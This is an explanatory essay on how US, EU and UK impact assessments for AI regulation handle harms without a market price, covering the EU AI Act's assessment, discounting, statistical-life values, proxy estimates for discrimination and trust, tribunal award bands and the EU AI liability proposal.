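# How impact assessments for AI rules treat harms that have no price

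## What an impact assessment does, and which AI harms it struggles to price

An impact assessment is a government's published analysis of the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Officials in the United States call it a regulatory impact analysis. The department that wants the rule usually writes the assessment. The people who will vote on the rule or sign it should be able to learn from the assessment who would bear the costs, who would benefit, and whether a milder rule would work nearly as well.

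The main difficulty in assessing rules on artificial intelligence is putting a price on their benefits. An assessor can estimate how many hours a company's staff will spend documenting an AI system and multiply the hours by a wage. But the harm that the documentation should prevent, such as an unfairly rejected job application, seldom has a price. Quantifying an effect means giving it a number, such as cases, deaths or people affected, while monetising it means turning that number into money. An agency can sometimes quantify an effect without being able to monetise it. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a rule against rape in prisons, where officials may be able to project how many rapes the rule will prevent but have no confidence in any dollar figure for them. (Cass Sunstein, a law professor, headed the White House office that reviews US regulations from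 2009 to 2012.) A non-monetised harm is one that an assessment describes, rates or counts but does not express in money.

### One assessment, stage by stage

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, began with the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), whose chapters follow the same order as most impact assessments.

An impact assessment starts by defining the problem. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists six: AI systems can create risks to safety and to fundamental rights, authorities struggle to enforce existing law against them, companies face legal uncertainty, mistrust slows the uptake of AI, and national governments may split the single market by each passing their own rules. Legal uncertainty, slow uptake and a divided market are commercial problems, so money is a natural measure of them, but it is a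 much less natural measure of a violated right.

Next the assessor describes the baseline, meaning what would happen if the government did nothing new. Every later cost and benefit is measured as a difference from this baseline. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) has a do-nothing option in which the EU passes its AI Act as drafted in April 2021. In its own baseline, the European Commission assumed that no AI-specific EU law would exist, but that revisions of the laws on machinery and product safety would go ahead. It cited forecasts of an EU market for AI worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, and warned that these might prove too optimistic if the public turned against the technology. (IBM had stopped selling facial recognition in June 2020 after claims that it discriminated.) For fundamental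 rights, the Commission's baseline includes only the expectation that violations may grow as AI develops. The benefit of a rule is the harm without it minus the harm with it, so an assessor who has no figure for the harm without the rule cannot calculate its benefit.

The Commission then considered five options: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk uses, those same requirements plus voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI, and binding requirements for all AI regardless of risk.

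The assessor sets out the costs and benefits of each option, but often in different terms. The European Commission estimated that complying with its preferred option would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, up to 4 or 5% of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding perhaps another 2 to 5%. It described the benefits to citizens in words, saying the option will reduce risks to their safety and fundamental rights. The summary tables in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) include costs as specific as €300 an hour for renewing an audit, but list the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable".

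The European Commission then compared the options on their effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other policies and proportionality, and preferred binding rules for high-risk uses with voluntary codes for the rest. By efficiency it meant the ratio of costs to benefits, which is hard to judge when one of the two has no number.

A review body usually checks an assessment before it goes forward. In this case the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own review panel, rejected the draft after a meeting in December 2020 and passed a revised version early in 2021.

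Politicians make the decision, and the assessment does not bind them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable with updates to October 2026, the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, and an amendment in 2026 postponed the rules for one large group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

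The finished Act also requires something with a confusingly similar name, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies and certain private deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must describe, before first using a high-risk system, whom it may harm, how, and what they will do if it does. This assessment covers one organisation's use of one system and requires no prices, whereas a government's impact assessment compares possible rules for a whole economy before any of them is law and puts prices on the effects it can.

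### How an effect gets a price

An assessor can look up some costs, such as wages, software and equipment. The European Commission's tables, for example, list an outside audit of a company's quality management at €1,000 to €2,000 a day because auditors charge about that much.

Safety and clean air have no market price, so economists estimate people's willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Economists can survey people or observe their choices. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety is a significant factor in which jobs people choose and which products they buy. If a dangerous job pays more than a similar safe one, the difference gives some indication of the price workers put on the danger.

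Governments use such evidence to estimate the value of a statistical life, the money value they place on preventing one expected death. The name misleads many people, because the figure does not put a price on any particular person. Sunstein gives the example of people who will pay at most $90 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Among 100,000 people who face that risk, one is expected to die, and together they would pay 100,000 × $90, or $9 million, to prevent that death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It rose because prices and real incomes rose. At the 2025 value, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk for one person is worth $142.

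The figure is less reliable than its decimal point suggests, because workers often don't know how dangerous their jobs are, as Sunstein concedes, and they choose jobs for many reasons. A single average can also miss what is worst about a particular kind of death. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although it projected costs of $546 million to $620 million and quantified benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It did so partly because the victims include very young children, sometimes with their own parents driving, and the standard value leaves out those parents' later suffering.

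Costs and benefits also fall in different years, and assessors count later ones for less, on the reasoning that people prefer to have a benefit sooner and that money spent today could have earned something elsewhere. This is discounting. With a discount rate r, an amount that arrives in t years is worth that amount divided by (1 + r)^t today. Adding up every year's monetised benefits minus its monetised costs, after discounting, gives the net present value:

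NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology worked over ten years with a rate of 3.5%.

Suppose a rule obliges companies to test their hiring software. The rule costs £10 million immediately and saves £3 million in legal disputes at the end of each of the next three years. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the savings are worth £2.90 million, £2.80 million and £2.71 million today, or about £8.4 million in total, so the net present value is −£1.6 million. Now suppose the tests also spare 500 people a year an unfair rejection, but nobody has put a price on this. The net present value is still −£1.6 million, and it would be the same with 5 people or 50,000, because a non-monetised benefit counts as zero in the headline figure.

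Discounting also reduces the weight given to AI harms that would build up slowly or happen far in the future. At a constant 3.5% a year, preventing £1 million of damage fifty years from now is worth about £179,000 today.

### Why an AI harm goes without a price

Sunstein separates three objections to putting numbers on a benefit. Regulators may lack the knowledge to do so, they may have the numbers but doubt that policy should be based on willingness to pay, or they may hold that no sum of money is equivalent to a good such as dignity. A slightly different division is more useful for AI. The second and third objections can be grouped together because more data would settle neither. Sunstein treats catastrophe as another gap in knowledge, but it should be a separate category because assessors cannot fill that gap by counting past cases.

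Missing data is the most ordinary reason a harm is hard to price. To price the damage from a recruitment tool that marks down women's applications, an assessor needs to know how many employers use such tools, how many applicants the tools screen, how far their rejection rates differ from those of a fair process, and how much pay a wrongly rejected applicant loses before finding other work. Someone could collect all these figures, but employers and software vendors hold most of them and often have no duty to publish them.

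The remedy for missing figures is to count the harms. Under the European Commission's monitoring plan, providers would report serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. National authorities would then pass on the totals for each field, such as recruitment, as absolute numbers and as shares of the applications in use and of the citizens concerned. An assessor who cannot wait for these figures can publish a range. For example, an agency might expect a rule to save between 2,000 and 4,000 lives but have no view on where in that range the true number lies. However, the counting starts only once the rule exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make the evidence harder to gather. A government that rejects a reporting rule because it lacks data may therefore lose its best way of collecting that data.

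For other harms, money is arguably the wrong measure. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), which is critical of the law, notes that the 2021 draft of the AI Act banned AI for subliminal psychological manipulation. Pricing that harm through willingness to pay would mean asking people what they would give to stop a seller from steering them without their awareness. Those who never noticed the manipulation would report no loss. A technique that works well also changes the preferences that the survey is meant to record, which makes the answers unreliable.

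Dignity is also hard to price. Sunstein supposes that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms. Few people would conclude that the government should charge them for access. He doubts that $200 is a good measure of the benefit, since access might improve these people's lives by far more than the cost would worsen the lives of those who pay.

He still wants to use numbers. A rule costs a specific sum, and a government that adopts or rejects it makes a trade-off whether or not it says so. He thinks it is better to make the trade-off openly. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't tell an assessor what the number should be. The practical choices are to argue openly, in words, that the protection is worth its cost, or to treat the right as a limit that no savings can justify crossing. EU legislators chose prohibition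 in 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the change. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

Assessors sometimes confuse missing data with the wrong measure. The tables in the European Commission's opinion use "not quantifiable" for what is impossible to calculate, and "not directly quantifiable" for what could in theory be calculated with many more data or a large number of assumptions. This distinction is sensible, but the tables put safety and fundamental rights in a single entry and label it impossible to calculate. Deaths and injuries should not carry that label, because the US Department of Transportation has issued guidance on valuing them since 1993. Breaches of rights can also be counted, since the Commission planned to monitor them. The difficulty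 is in monetising them, because no one can readily give their value in euros. Resolving that requires argument about values, rather than the better records that would remedy a shortage of accident figures.

Catastrophe differs from both. Suppose that a future AI model gave a small group the help it needed to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Deaths have an official price, so the assessor can value the harm, at least on paper, but doesn't know its probability. A million deaths at $14.2 million each come to $14.2 trillion. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, a rule that removed it would be worth about $1.4 billion a year; if the chance is 1 in 10 million, about $1.4 million. The first figure would justify a costly safety regime and the second would barely fund a small office, but the assessor has no record of past cases to help choose between them. The price also becomes doubtful at this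 scale, because economists derived it from small risks to individuals in a society that otherwise carries on as before.

Sunstein uses an old distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where officials can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. In the worst case, which he calls ignorance, they cannot specify the outcomes either. Writers on AI policy often speak of deep uncertainty, where no one can estimate the probabilities with reasonable confidence. Counting more cases is the right response to biased hiring, but a poor one to catastrophic harms, because the decisive observation would be the catastrophe itself. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis does not easily fit AI rules when this uncertainty is combined with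 near-existential risk. They consider asking how large a rule's benefit would have to be to cover its cost, and they think it reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution. They also want governments to treat an AI rule as something they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in.

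## What US, EU and UK guidance says about effects without a price

The US, the EU and the UK each publish instructions for analysts that limit how officials can assess an AI rule. Under all three, a benefit can justify a rule even if nobody can price it. The instructions differ on how analysts should present such benefits, and the US has changed its guidance twice since late 2023.

### The United States

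US presidents set the basic test through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. In 1981 Ronald Reagan told agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society would outweigh the costs. Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which directs agencies to make a reasoned determination that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs and to consider effects that are hard to quantify. The new verb gives agencies more room, because showing that benefits outweigh costs more or less requires a total for each, whereas an official can reasonably judge that a benefit without a number justifies a cost.

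Executive Order 13563, which Barack Obama issued in 2011, allows agencies to consider, and discuss in words, values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, where appropriate and where the law permits. Its examples are equity, human dignity, fairness and distributive impacts (who gains and who loses). These values are close to what people fear losing when software decides who gets a job or a loan. Because the order uses the word "may", an agency can leave dignity out of an assessment without violating the order.

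The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, gives the detailed instructions in Circular A-4, first issued in September 2003. OMB tells agencies to monetise what they can, to count what they cannot monetise, and to describe the rest. Analysts should list the unquantified effects in a table and highlight the most important, considering how certain, large and reversible each one is. If those effects could change the conclusion, analysts should use breakeven analysis to work out how large they would have to be to do so.

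OMB warned that cost-benefit analysis "can even be misleading" when important effects have no price. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden 2019), a study of how agencies behave in practice, opens with that quotation. OMB also told analysts that the option with the largest monetised net benefit is not necessarily the most efficient.

In November 2023 OMB replaced the circular. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited reviewers of the draft, recalls that research on regulatory analysis had grown enough in twenty years to warrant a substantial update. The trade publication ExecutiveGov lists discounting, effects on different groups, geographical scope and non-monetised effects among the subjects OMB revised.

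The new discount rate mattered a great deal for catastrophic and other distant harms. In 2003 OMB told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%, and let them add a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. In 2023 it set a main rate of 2%. Preventing $1 million of damage fifty years from now is worth about $34,000 today at 7%, $228,000 at 3% and $372,000 at 2%. An AI rule aimed at slow or distant damage could therefore look about eleven times as valuable at 2% as at 7%.

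The 2023 version of Circular A-4 replaced the 2003 text (OMB, 2023), and agencies began to apply it on 1 March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Eleven months later, in Executive Order 14192, Donald Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, so US analysts are using the older guidance again. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out as odd that OMB had made similar revisions in 2023 to Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending, and had not rescinded them when Robinson wrote.

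The 2003 circular handles extreme risks mainly through probabilities. For rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, agencies must present a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties, and they can use expert judgement where data is limited. This works reasonably well for floods or engine failures but helps much less with an AI-assisted pandemic, because if experts disagree widely about the probability, the analysis will only reproduce their disagreement.

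### The European Union

EU impact assessments are based on an agreement that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in April 2016. The three institutions agreed that assessments should cover economic, social and environmental impacts in a balanced way, respect fundamental rights, and use both qualitative and quantitative analysis, without ranking quantitative analysis higher.

The European Commission's guidance for its staff is set out in its Better Regulation Guidelines (November 2021) and a longer Toolbox (December 2025), both available on its *Better regulation* page. Staff should quantify impacts where they can, describe them where they cannot, and match their effort to what is at stake. The Commission can therefore accept an assessment that describes a benefit without quantifying it, as it did when it called the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights "not quantifiable".

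The Toolbox also includes multi-criteria analysis, which needs no common unit and so can include rights without pricing them. An analyst chooses criteria, such as cost and protection of rights, scores each option on every criterion, and usually combines the scores with weights. The weights may determine which option ranks first. Suppose a light AI rule scores 5 out of 5 on cost and 2 on rights, while a strict rule scores 2 on cost and 4 on rights. With equal weights, the light rule has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If rights count twice as much as cost, the strict rule has the higher average, 3.3 to 3.

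EU officials can also apply the precautionary principle to extreme risks. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protection against serious harm. The EU treaties prescribe it for environmental policy. It lets officials argue for protection before anyone can estimate the probability of harm, but it does not set the level of protection.

In an April 2026 communication, the European Commission promised to gradually incorporate new principles, including "simplicity by design", into its Guidelines and Toolbox. It said that new initiatives should still come with high-quality impact assessments. The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) describes how the group and more than 60 other organisations, trade unions and academics warned in June that the planned overhaul would instead make it easier to skip impact assessments and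 public consultations. The Commission has since replied to them point by point.

If the critics are right, the overhaul could affect how non-monetised harms are treated more than any advice about method. Companies know what a rule would cost them and can tell the Commission without an impact assessment. But people often do not know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, so without an assessment their losses may go unrecorded.

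### The United Kingdom

Of the three, the UK most explicitly allows officials to rely on unpriced benefits. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on assessing proposals for spending and regulation, took its current form on 5 February 2026, and earlier editions have been withdrawn. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that includes costs and benefits that can't be expressed in money. Under the guidance, officials should not set a minimum benefit-cost ratio, which is monetised benefits divided by monetised costs. A proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has significant unmonetisable benefits, but it should face rigorous scrutiny.

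The Treasury stated this explicitly because officials kept treating the benefit-cost ratio as a test. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on these ratios among the problems that the new edition should fix. Better wording alone may not be enough, since a 2020 review had already tried to correct the same habit.

Under UK guidance, analysts should monetise an effect if possible, count it if not, and otherwise describe it. When a proposal's main benefits have no price, the UK government recommends cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts only the costs in money. It names national security as an area where this is often necessary. Suppose one testing rule for hiring software would prevent 400 unfair rejections at a cost of £2 million, and another would prevent 900 at a cost of £6 million. The first rule is more efficient, preventing 200 rejections per million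 pounds compared with 150 for the second, but this doesn't show whether preventing another 500 is worth another £4 million. To help decide, analysts can calculate a switching value, the UK term for the figure at which a conclusion changes. Here, the second rule is worth the extra money if preventing one unfair rejection is worth at least £8,000.

The UK government disagrees with the Commission about scoring. It advises against simple weighting and scoring because it says the method "lacks an objective basis" and can reduce transparency. It accepts a stricter version, which it calls multi-criteria decision analysis, for narrowing a long list of options. Participants set the weights by swing weighting, which means asking how much it matters to move from the worst available option to the best on each criterion. If the options differ by only £1 million in cost but by thousands of unfair rejections,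 fairness should get most of the weight. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but people judge a specific trade-off rather than whether they care more about fairness or money in general.

A department can also list legal requirements or ethical standards among the conditions that every option must meet. Analysts drop any option that fails one of these conditions before they compare costs in detail. An unpriced value can therefore decide the outcome without anyone weighing it against money.

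For regulations, departments must also follow the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), which is stricter about quantifying business costs than other effects. When a department first proposes a rule, it should quantify the impact on business, even if only roughly, but it may leave other impacts unquantified. The final assessment must give four monetary figures: the total net present value to society, the net present value to business, and the yearly direct costs to business and to households. The household figure covers money and time but not general welfare. The framework has no equivalent requirement to count the people a rule would protect.

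The size of the business impact also determines whether a department has to write a full assessment. The usual threshold is £10 million a year in direct costs or savings to business, so a secondary rule that costs AI companies £9 million a year can fall below it, however serious the harm it should prevent. A bill in Parliament that regulates business needs an assessment however small its impact, so a general AI law would need one, but the detailed rules made under it might not.

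UK departments summarise their findings on a scorecard, colouring each impact green for positive, red for negative, amber for neutral or blue for uncertain. Under the UK government's *Template for options assessment*, the overall rating for society should take non-monetised impacts into account, so a rule with a negative net present value can still get a green rating.

The blue label is a poor fit for extreme risks. Under the framework's technical note, analysts should use it when an impact is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range. Tail risks, which are extremely severe outcomes of low or unknown probability, don't meet this condition, because most likely nothing happens and there is a small chance of disaster. The label also doesn't show how much is at stake, so a minister who sees blue cannot tell whether analysts are unsure about a few million pounds or about a pandemic.

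*The Green Book* asks analysts to consider tail risks "proportionately" and warns that the usual summaries of uncertainty often miss them. One such summary is the P90 value, the level that costs do not exceed in nine cases out of ten. If a disaster costing £10 billion has a 1% chance, the P90 cost is zero, although the expected cost is £100 million.

Two standard UK appraisal practices reduce the weight given to distant catastrophes. Analysts normally assess a regulation over ten years, unless the department agrees a longer period with the Treasury, so the assessment of a rule that would prevent a disaster in year fifteen counts ten years of costs and omits that benefit. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* also includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk in the standard 3.5% discount rate, because a catastrophe could wipe out a policy's later benefits. This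 allowance slightly reduces the value of every future benefit, including the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely. A lower discount rate of 1.5% for lives and health partly offsets the effect.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must analysts list effects without a price? | Yes, in a table that highlights the most important | Yes, in words if figures are not available | Yes, as counts or descriptions |
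| May these effects decide the outcome? | Yes, if officials judge that benefits justify costs | Yes, as part of a comparison on several criteria | Yes, even if the benefit-cost ratio is below one |
| Which method comes first? | Money, with breakeven analysis for important gaps | Money where proportionate, with multi-criteria analysis available | Money, with cost-effectiveness analysis or switching values for the rest |
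| How should analysts treat extreme risks? | Formal analysis of uncertainty for the largest rules | The precautionary principle may apply | Consider them "proportionately" |

### What agencies do in practice

Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, examined 45 cost-benefit analyses that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote for major final rules between 2002 and 2015. Most of these rules had economic effects of at least $100 million. In 36 of the 45 analyses (80%), the EPA left out, for lack of data, a category of benefits that the agency itself called important, significant or substantial, or potentially so.

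Thirteen of the rules aimed to reduce hazardous air pollutants, but the EPA put no money value on that reduction in any of them. Almost all the monetised benefits came from a side effect, because the equipment that removes these pollutants also removes fine particles, whose damage to health the EPA can price.

The 80% figure measures how common the gaps are, but not their size. Sinden relied on the EPA's own descriptions of the missing benefits, and an agency defending its rule has a reason to call them important. But she chose the EPA because people usually regard its analyses as the best in the US government, and she counted only gaps due to poor data, excluding benefits left unpriced for moral reasons.

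Other counts suggest that the problem extends beyond the EPA. Sinden cites a study by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 analyses by US agencies. Only two fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 quantified no benefits. She also cites Andrea Renda's review of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments, which found that only 28% monetised any benefits. That review dates from 2006, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission works today.

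These gaps can lead a government to choose too weak a version of a rule, even when the rule's priced benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a light AI rule costs £50 million and has priced benefits of £60 million, while a strict one costs £80 million and has priced benefits of £70 million. On these figures, the light rule is better by £20 million. But if the strict rule also prevents discrimination that the light one would miss, and preventing it is worth more than £20 million, the strict rule is better. Sinden concludes that agencies with important unquantified benefits can rarely identify the most efficient level of regulation, which formal cost-benefit analysis is meant to find.

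Officials also have some discretion over what they call unquantifiable. When the first Trump administration proposed to repeal a rule protecting wetlands, the EPA moved benefits that it had earlier quantified into the unquantifiable category. This cut the previous administration's estimate of the rule's benefits by 85 to 90%, so the monetised benefits no longer exceeded the costs. The EPA could still have judged that the unpriced benefits justified the rule, but it was also free to give them very little weight, and it used the new analysis to support repeal.

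Assessors of AI rules start with less evidence than the EPA. To quantify the health damage from a pollutant, EPA analysts establish that it causes a disease, estimate how the risk rises with the dose and how many people receive each dose, and then multiply the risk by the number of people. If a chemical raises each worker's lifetime chance of cancer by 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 workers are exposed, the analysts expect one extra case. An assessor of a rule against manipulative chatbots would need to know how the harm grows with use and how much each group of users is exposed. Toxicologists have spent decades building such estimates for chemicals, and the EPA still lacked important data in four out of five analyses.

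Sinden uses lead in petrol as an example of data that arrived only after the government had acted. The EPA phased out leaded petrol, with great benefit to public health. Researchers could measure how much the lead had harmed children only once the phase-out was well under way, because they could then compare children with higher and lower exposure. She argues that the phase-out might never have happened if the EPA had needed a fully quantified case before it began.

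## Putting a money value on a harm by proxy

When a harm has no price, an assessor can borrow one. A proxy value is a money figure taken from something measurable, such as lost pay or court damages, to stand for the harm. The assessor estimates what the stand-in costs society in total, what share of that cost AI causes, and what share of the AI-caused part the rule would prevent. Multiplying the three gives the benefit:

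benefit = total cost × share due to AI × share the rule prevents

Because the estimates are multiplied together, one that is ten times too high makes the result ten times too high.

The UK's 2023 assessment of AI regulation has two calculations of this kind, one about discrimination and one about public trust. Both come from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics.

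### Discrimination, measured by lost output

Cebr (2018), an economics consultancy, put the cost of workplace discrimination to the UK economy at £127 billion. It attributed £123 billion of this to gender, £2.6 billion to ethnicity and £2 billion to sexual orientation. Frontier Economics then supposed that AI was responsible for 1% of this discrimination and that regulation could make a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely:

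£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology repeated the calculation and reported a benefit of "roughly £100m". Neither of the percentages in it comes from data, and the consultants introduced both with the words "we could hypothesise". Using 0.1% and 2% instead would give £2.5 million, while 5% and 20% would give £1.27 billion, about 500 times as much.

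The department also did not know what period the £127 billion covered because, as it explained in a footnote, the original report was no longer available online. A news article from the time, *Discrimination costs the UK £127bn a year, claims study* (Webber, 2018), describes the sum as output lost every year. A single benefit of £127 million is much less than the £387 million that the government's preferred option would cost over ten years. But £127 million a year for ten years is worth about £1.06 billion at the department's discount rate of 3.5%, more than enough to make that option's net present value positive.

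The £127 billion is a doubtful measure of discrimination. According to Webber, the researchers analysed pay in more than 500 workplaces, assumed that lower pay reflected lower hourly output caused by discrimination, and scaled the result up to the whole economy. But if an employer underpays a woman who produces as much as her male colleagues, she suffers discrimination while the employer keeps the difference and national output does not fall. Pay can also hide discrimination. The same study found that employees of mixed ethnic background earned £152 a week more than white colleagues, which on a pay measure would suggest that they face none. DESIblitz's *Discrimination and Poor Diversity costs UK Economy* quotes a statement about the study that calls its result, about 7% of GDP, an "upper-bound estimate".

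Other proxies for racial disadvantage give much larger figures. Business in the Community's *Addressing racial disparities could benefit UK economy by £37 billion* puts the yearly gain from closing ethnic gaps in pay and employment at 14 times Cebr's £2.6 billion. Gloucestershire County Council's *The business case* cites a government-sponsored review from 2017 that put it at £24 billion. Both estimates include people who are out of work or stuck in junior jobs for any reason, not only discrimination. They may still be more accurate for a rule on hiring software, because a biased hiring tool mostly harms people by keeping them out of jobs. With the same 1% and 10%, the benefit to ethnic minorities would be £2.6 million, £24 million or £37 million a year, depending on the source.

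### Trust, measured by company profits

The other calculation assumes that regulation makes people trust AI more and that they then buy more of it. For the preferred option in 2023, the department calculated:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

| Figure | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Rise in average trust, in points on a scale from 1 to 5 | Expert opinion |
| 40% | Share of perceived risk that regulation affects (two kinds of risk out of five) | A study of online shopping, plus judgement |
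| 0.12 | Change in the intention to buy for each point of perceived risk | The same study of online shopping |
| £11,232 million | Revenue of UK AI companies in 2023 | Government estimate |
| 10% | Profit margin | Standard assumption |

Frontier Economics found almost no independent evidence on how regulation changes trust, so it interviewed stakeholders and AI experts. Based on their answers, it assumed that transparency requirements would raise trust by half a point among the customers they affected, and that bans on the worst systems would raise it by a quarter of a point. It assumed that mandatory checks on high-risk systems would not raise trust at all, because most people would never hear of them. In this model, a check therefore has no value unless the public notices it, however much harm it prevents.

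The consultants averaged the figures, weighting each by the share of the market affected, and got 0.08 points for a central AI regulator. Adding the effects together would have given almost 0.5 points, and it is not obvious why someone who benefits from both a ban and a transparency rule should gain only the average of the two. The consultants also expected regulation through existing regulators to increase trust more than a central regulator would, by 0.13 points. The department reversed that order, with 0.05 for existing regulators and 0.08 for a central one, because its version of regulation through existing regulators placed no new duties on business, while the consultants' version required transparency from all AI companies. Still, the ranking depends on a few experts' guesses about a scale whose starting point nobody had measured.

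The inference from trust to sales is even weaker. Multiplying revenue directly by the change in intention to buy implies that a one-unit rise in intention would double sales. Frontier Economics warned that its use of the shopping study might overstate the effect.

The main problem is that the £2.7 million measures extra profit for AI companies, not any reduction in harm, and better data would not solve this. If a reassuring label raised trust by 0.05 points without making any product safer, the estimated benefit would be the same. The department also counted the profits that companies would lose if closer scrutiny forced some AI systems off the market, which it put at £3.7 million in 2023. Its calculation therefore treats the removal of a harmful system as a loss and leaves out the harm the system would have done.

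### Court awards for hurt feelings

Courts already put a money value on some harms that have no market price. When an employer in Great Britain discriminates unlawfully, an employment tribunal can award the victim compensation for injury to feelings on top of any lost earnings. Tribunals use three ranges, called the Vento bands after a police officer whose case reached the Court of Appeal in 2002. *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (Walker and Clarke, 2026) gives the current amounts, which rise with retail prices.

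| Type of case | Band in 2002 | Band for claims from 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious, such as a one-off act | £500 to £5,000 | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Serious | £5,000 to £15,000 | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Most serious, such as a long campaign of harassment | £15,000 to £25,000 | £37,700 to £62,900 |

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology quoted an older version of the bands to put the benefits of AI regulation in context, but did not multiply them by a number of cases. Doing so can change an assessment's result. The testing rule for hiring software in the earlier example had a net present value of −£1.6 million over three years and also spared 500 people a year an unfair rejection. If each rejection counts as £1,300, the bottom of the lowest band, the net present value rises to about £0.2 million. At £12,600, it rises to about £16 million.

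The Court of Appeal, which set the bands, called translating hurt feelings into money "an artificial exercise" and fixed the amounts mainly by comparing them with other awards. A tribunal had given the police officer £74,000 for non-financial harm, more than the guideline for total deafness and loss of speech. The court cut this to £32,000, while stressing that it did not take the discrimination any less seriously. The bands therefore keep awards in proportion to one another, but they do not measure what people would give up to avoid discrimination.

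Awards also depend on the victim's reaction. Blake Morgan's *Guidance on injury to feelings awards* describes a Mr Komeng, who suffered discrimination over a considerable period but received an award in the lowest band. He had shown "remarkable resilience", and the tribunal found him less badly affected than others might have been. Awarding less to a resilient person is defensible when the aim is to compensate that person, but a government has no reason to value a rule less because it protects resilient people. Tribunals can also differ widely over the same facts. In *Eddie Stobart Limited v Caitlin Graham* (2025), a judge in the Employment Appeal Tribunal found an award of £10,000 manifestly excessive, and Chambers' *How do employment tribunals calculate compensation for injury to feelings awards* reports that the new figure was £2,000.

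AI widens the gap between tribunal awards and harm. If a program rejects an applicant because of her sex and she never finds out, she loses a job but has no hurt feelings to compensate and brings no claim. An assessor who counted only tribunal awards would miss her loss, so the award bands work best as one part of an estimate that also includes lost pay.

### Immaterial harm in the EU's liability proposal

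In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove in court that an AI system had harmed them. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) defines immaterial harm as a loss that does not affect a person's assets, wealth or income and that no market price can measure objectively. Its examples include discrimination, damage to reputation, loss of confidentiality and mental suffering.

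The European Parliament had asked for EU-wide compensation for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The European Commission left the matter to national law. It argued that AI does not create new types of damage, and that a special rule would let some victims claim for a harm only if AI had caused it. It also expected the new concept to fit badly into national legal systems, doubted that differences between countries hindered trade, and feared widening the gap between the rules on contracts and those on other civil claims. French and Spanish law generally allows compensation for immaterial harm, while German and Polish law allows it only where a statute says so. An assessor who used court awards as a proxy across the EU would therefore give the same humiliation different values in different countries, including zero in some cases.

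These are reasonable legal arguments for leaving compensation alone, but they don't explain why the assessment has no estimate of what victims would gain. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces the draft's tables. They list AI market growth of €500 million to €1.1 billion, based on an assumed 5% gain in the part of the market that legal uncertainty affected. They also list a consumer gain of €11.5 million to €19.1 million for robot vacuum cleaners alone. The entry for the compensation that victims would otherwise miss is "No quantified estimates available".

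The draft contained a possible proxy. The Commission expected liability insurance premiums to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year, because companies would have to pay for damage that victims had previously borne themselves. Most of that money would go to victims, so the increase, minus insurers' costs and profits, is a rough estimate of their gain. The Commission counted it only as a cost. Counting it as a benefit would still have left out any harm that national law doesn't compensate.

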